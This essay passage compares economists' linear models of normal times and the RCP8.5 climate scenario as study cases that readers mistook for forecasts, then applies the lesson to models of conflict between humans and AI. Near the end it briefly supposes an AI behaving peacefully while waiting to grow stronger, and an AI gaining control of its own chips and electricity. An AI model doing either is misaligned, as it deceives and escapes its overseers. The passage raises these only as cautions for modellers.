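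### The defence that the models were for normal times

After the crisis, researchers began building banks and credit into the standard models, and regulators made banks hold more capital. Blanchard was less sure that the standard models should also describe the dark corners. He argued that if policy keeps the economy well away from them, models of normal times may still be largely appropriate, and economists can use separate models of systemic risk to detect when danger is near. He thought combining the two kinds of model might be beyond economists' abilities at that stage.

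This makes linearity a domain assumption. The assumption is reasonable, since most years are normal and a central bank deciding on a small change in interest rates may learn little from a model of bank runs. But users cannot tell from a model of normal times when those times are ending. In the example, the straight line fits small price falls almost equally well whether the danger begins near 20 percent or near 15. The defence therefore depends on how well the separate warning system works. A later article, Central Banking's *Dark corners*, reports that central banks are still struggling to perfect their models and scenario analysis.

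### A high-emissions scenario with a strong signal

Climate scientists cannot know how much carbon dioxide people will emit, so they run their models on a few agreed scenarios. RCP8.5 was the highest of four they prepared for a 2013–14 assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The number refers to radiative forcing, the extra energy that greenhouse gases and other human influences trap. In this scenario it reaches 8.5 watts per square metre in 2100, compared with 2.6, 4.5 and 6 in the others.

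*RCP 8.5* (Riahi, Rao and colleagues, 2011) describes a scenario developed from an older one of a divided world with slow technological progress. The population reaches 12 billion by 2100, incomes grow slowly, and no government adopts a climate policy. Energy use almost triples and coal use rises almost tenfold. The energy needed per dollar of output falls by only 0.5 percent a year, about half the historical rate. Over a century, that difference alone means using about 1.65 times as much energy for the same output.

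Each of these assumptions had some support in earlier research, but together they put the scenario near the top of the published range. It was placed there because the four scenarios were meant to span that range.

RCP8.5's high forcing also made the effect of greenhouse gases easier to distinguish from natural year-to-year variation in temperature and rainfall. Scientists can reduce this noise by averaging many runs of a model, but it shrinks only with the square root of the number of runs. If the climate's response is proportional to forcing, the signal under RCP4.5 is about 53 percent as strong as under RCP8.5. Measuring it with the same relative precision would then take about 3.6 times as many runs, each of which requires a lot of computing time.

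In slides on designing the next set of scenarios, O'Neill (2015) lists "high signal/noise" among the features that would make a scenario useful to other modelling projects. O'Neill, Tebaldi and colleagues (2016), in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project (ScenarioMIP) for CMIP6*, report that two scenarios probably have to differ by at least 0.3 °C in global temperature for local temperatures to differ detectably across more than half of the world's land. The gap has to be much wider for rainfall. They kept a scenario at 8.5, now named SSP5-8.5, partly so that scientists could compare new results with old ones. They also warned that a scenario a computer model can produce may still be unattainable in the real world.

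A scientist can study how warming shifts rainfall using an unlikely emissions scenario. The result may still be informative about a future with less warming if the shift is roughly proportional to warming. But scaling the result down relies on the same kind of linear approximation that failed in the economists' models. It would badly misjudge the damage to a coral reef that survives 1.5 °C of warming but dies at 2 °C.

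### How it became "business as usual"

The misleading label comes partly from the scenario's creators. Riahi and colleagues wrote that RCP8.5 was a "relatively conservative business as usual case" compared with other scenarios. They seem to have meant a world with no climate policy and cautious assumptions about technology, since the same paper calls the scenario's emissions comparatively high.

Other researchers kept the phrase "business-as-usual" but changed its meaning. A paper on coral experiments, *A framework for experimental scenarios of global change in marine systems*, applies it to RCP8.5 because nobody in that scenario tries to cut emissions. A paper on South Korea, *Analyzing climate change impacts on health, energy, water resources, and biodiversity sectors*, describes RCP8.5 as what will happen if current emissions continue. That is wrong, because emissions in RCP8.5 grow considerably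 throughout the century. The Korean paper then estimates the effect of policy by comparing the damage under RCP8.5 with the damage under RCP4.5. If the world was never heading for RCP8.5, this comparison overstates what policy achieved, because it includes damage that probably would not have happened even without it.

The Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium (2021) reported that scientific and popular writing widely used the label "business as usual" for RCP8.5. The climate researchers Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters had objected to it the year before in *Emissions – the ‘business as usual’ story is misleading*. They put warming under existing policies at about 3 °C by 2100, compared with nearly 5 °C under RCP8.5. Emissions that high would generally require a fivefold increase in coal use, which exceeds some estimates of recoverable coal.

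A later calculation also makes RCP8.5 look very unlikely as a forecast. *High radiative forcing climate scenario relevance analyzed with a ten-million-member ensemble* compares RCP8.5's successor, SSP5-8.5, with a large set of probabilistic projections. In those projections, the chance that emissions in 2100 will exceed those in SSP5-8.5 is well below 1 percent. This figure depends on the judgments behind the projections, but the scenario would still be unlikely if the true chance were ten times higher.

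The climate modeller Gavin Schmidt (2020), in *BAU wow wow*, was happy for scientists to stop saying "business as usual" but did not find the point very substantive. That seems fair for research into how the atmosphere works, where the results do not depend on the scenario's name, but less fair for the Korean comparison, where the name determined what the authors subtracted from what.

### The case for keeping extreme scenarios

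Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy (2020), in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions*, replied that the scenario had been accurate so far, with total emissions since 2005 within 1 percent of those in RCP8.5. They also found it the best match for emissions up to mid-century under current and stated policies, and argued that these decades matter most for many decisions. Woodwell Climate Research Center's *“Worst case” CO2 emissions scenario is best match for assessing climate risk*, an account from their own institute, quotes them as saying "we'd have to create it" if RCP8.5 did not exist.

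A simple calculation shows the limits of this reply. Suppose a scenario's emissions start at 40 billion tonnes in 2005 and grow by 1 percent a year until 2100, while actual emissions match them until 2020 and then stay constant. By 2050, the actual total since 2005 would be only 10 percent below the scenario's. By 2100, it would be 31 percent below, and yearly emissions would be less than half the scenario's.

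The match up to 2020 is therefore poor evidence about 2100, though someone assessing flood risk in 2040 would lose little by using the high scenario. Schwalm and colleagues also called emissions at the RCP8.5 level in 2100 "highly plausible", but their 15 years of data give that claim little support.

Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Climate Endgame*, call catastrophic climate change "a dangerously underexplored topic". They cite an analysis of IPCC reports which found that warming of 3 °C or more received too little coverage given its likelihood. They attribute this partly to the focus on the Paris Agreement's targets of 1.5 and 2 °C, and partly to a scientific culture that avoids drama. Assessing how one disaster might set off another is also harder than assessing each separately.

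This is compatible with the criticism of RCP8.5, because extreme warming does not require extreme emissions. The IPCC's best estimate is that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air eventually warms the planet by 3 °C, but Kemp and colleagues cite an 18 percent chance that the figure is above 4.5 °C. In recent climate models, the hottest quarter of results for the second-highest emissions scenario are much warmer than the coolest quarter for the highest scenario.

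Kemp and colleagues also note that higher economic growth could make the RCP8.5 scenario 35 percent more likely, though this would raise a probability of 1 percent to only 1.35 percent. Their stronger argument is that sensible risk management has to include bad outcomes even when nobody can estimate their probability. That justifies studying 4 °C of warming and its effects on food supplies and governments, but not describing 4 °C as the expected result of current policy.

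### What the newest scenarios did with the high case

Climate research groups run their models on common scenarios as part of the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project, or CMIP, now in its seventh phase. In *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) conclude that emissions as high as those in SSP5-8.5 "have become implausible". They cite the falling cost of renewable energy, the emergence of climate policy and recent emissions trends.

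They replaced it with a lower scenario named High, with emissions "as high as plausible". In this scenario, governments abandon existing climate policies, and the rapid fall in the cost of renewable energy may stop. It is meant for studying tipping points, extreme weather and the limits of adaptation. Van Vuuren and colleagues state that High is neither a business-as-usual scenario nor the no-policy reference for the other scenarios.

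The Medium scenario extends the policies in force in 2025, and its designers warn against treating it as the most likely future either. They expect the seven scenarios to produce between about 1.5 and almost 3.5 °C of warming by 2100. These are central estimates, and warming could still exceed 4 °C, according to IAMC's *Scenarios for CMIP7*, a summary from the consortium of scenario modellers.

Van Vuuren and colleagues decline to give probabilities, because any figures would depend on judgments that many of their peers do not share. They say only that scenarios at the edges of the range are probably less likely than those inside it. This is honest, but users still have to weigh the scenarios somehow, and many will probably treat the Medium scenario as the forecast anyway.

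They also did not try to match the old forcing levels. To compare generations of climate models, they recommend a separate set of standard experiments. In one, carbon dioxide rises by 1 percent a year, doubling in about 70 years. In another, it quadruples at once. These experiments give a very strong signal, and nobody is likely to mistake the quadrupling for a forecast.

The old label still caused trouble after the change. *On the death of RCP8.5* (Hausfather, Peters and Forster, 2026) reports that the US president claimed the United Nations had admitted its RCP8.5 projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" Supporters of climate policy can misuse the scenario too, by treating the whole gap between RCP8.5 and today's outlook as progress. The article argues that a fairer starting point is the average of published scenarios without new climate policy, about 3.5 °C. From there, policy and technology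 have lowered expected warming by about 0.7 °C, compared with 1.7 °C from RCP8.5.

### From study case to forecast

The economists modeled calm conditions because they could solve the equations there, and the climate scientists modeled an extreme scenario because they could detect its effects. Both choices suited the research, but they misled people who read them as forecasts. Policymakers before 2008 worried too little about a crash, while readers of climate studies could come to expect more warming than existing policies made likely.

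The calm decades before 2008 fitted the linear economic models, and emissions up to 2020 fitted the RCP8.5 climate scenario, so both forecasts seemed well supported. But neither record could show what would happen further from the starting point, where the alternatives differed most. A few years of uneasy peace between humans and a moderately capable AI would also be weak evidence that parity was stable, because an AI waiting to grow stronger might behave the same way.

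Most of those who misread RCP8.5 had not designed it, so clearer labels could have helped them. In macroeconomics, by contrast, Blanchard's account is that many economists came to believe in the world of their own models. Labels would help less there, because the people who would write them no longer see the need.

People who model conflict with an AI should therefore say why they assumed even odds, mainly to help other researchers. If they assumed them because equal players make the game easier to solve, others know to check whether the results depend on the equality. If they assumed them because small changes have their largest effect near even odds, others know to expect smaller effects elsewhere. Giving the reason is like telling climate scientists that a scenario has a strong signal.

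Officials who might base a law on the model need to know the range of odds over which its advice holds, how long that range might last, and what would show that an AI had left it. They also need the modeller's estimate of how likely parity is, or a statement that there isn't one. If the model compares a world with AI property rights to a world without them, officials need to know that the model assumes parity in both. The difference between the two worlds is the law's benefit at even odds, which may be much larger than its expected benefit, just as the gap between RCP8.5 and a milder scenario exaggerates what climate policy has achieved.

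Journalists and others who read only a summary may see only the name of the case. If it is called the "baseline" or "default," they could easily mistake it for the expected future. "Even-odds test case" is clumsy but much harder to misread.

As a precaution, modellers can write down in advance which observations would make them stop using the model. One might be an AI gaining control of its own supply of chips and electricity. Another might be a new AI so much more capable that earlier estimates of its chances are of little use. Someone who did not build the model should check for these observations.
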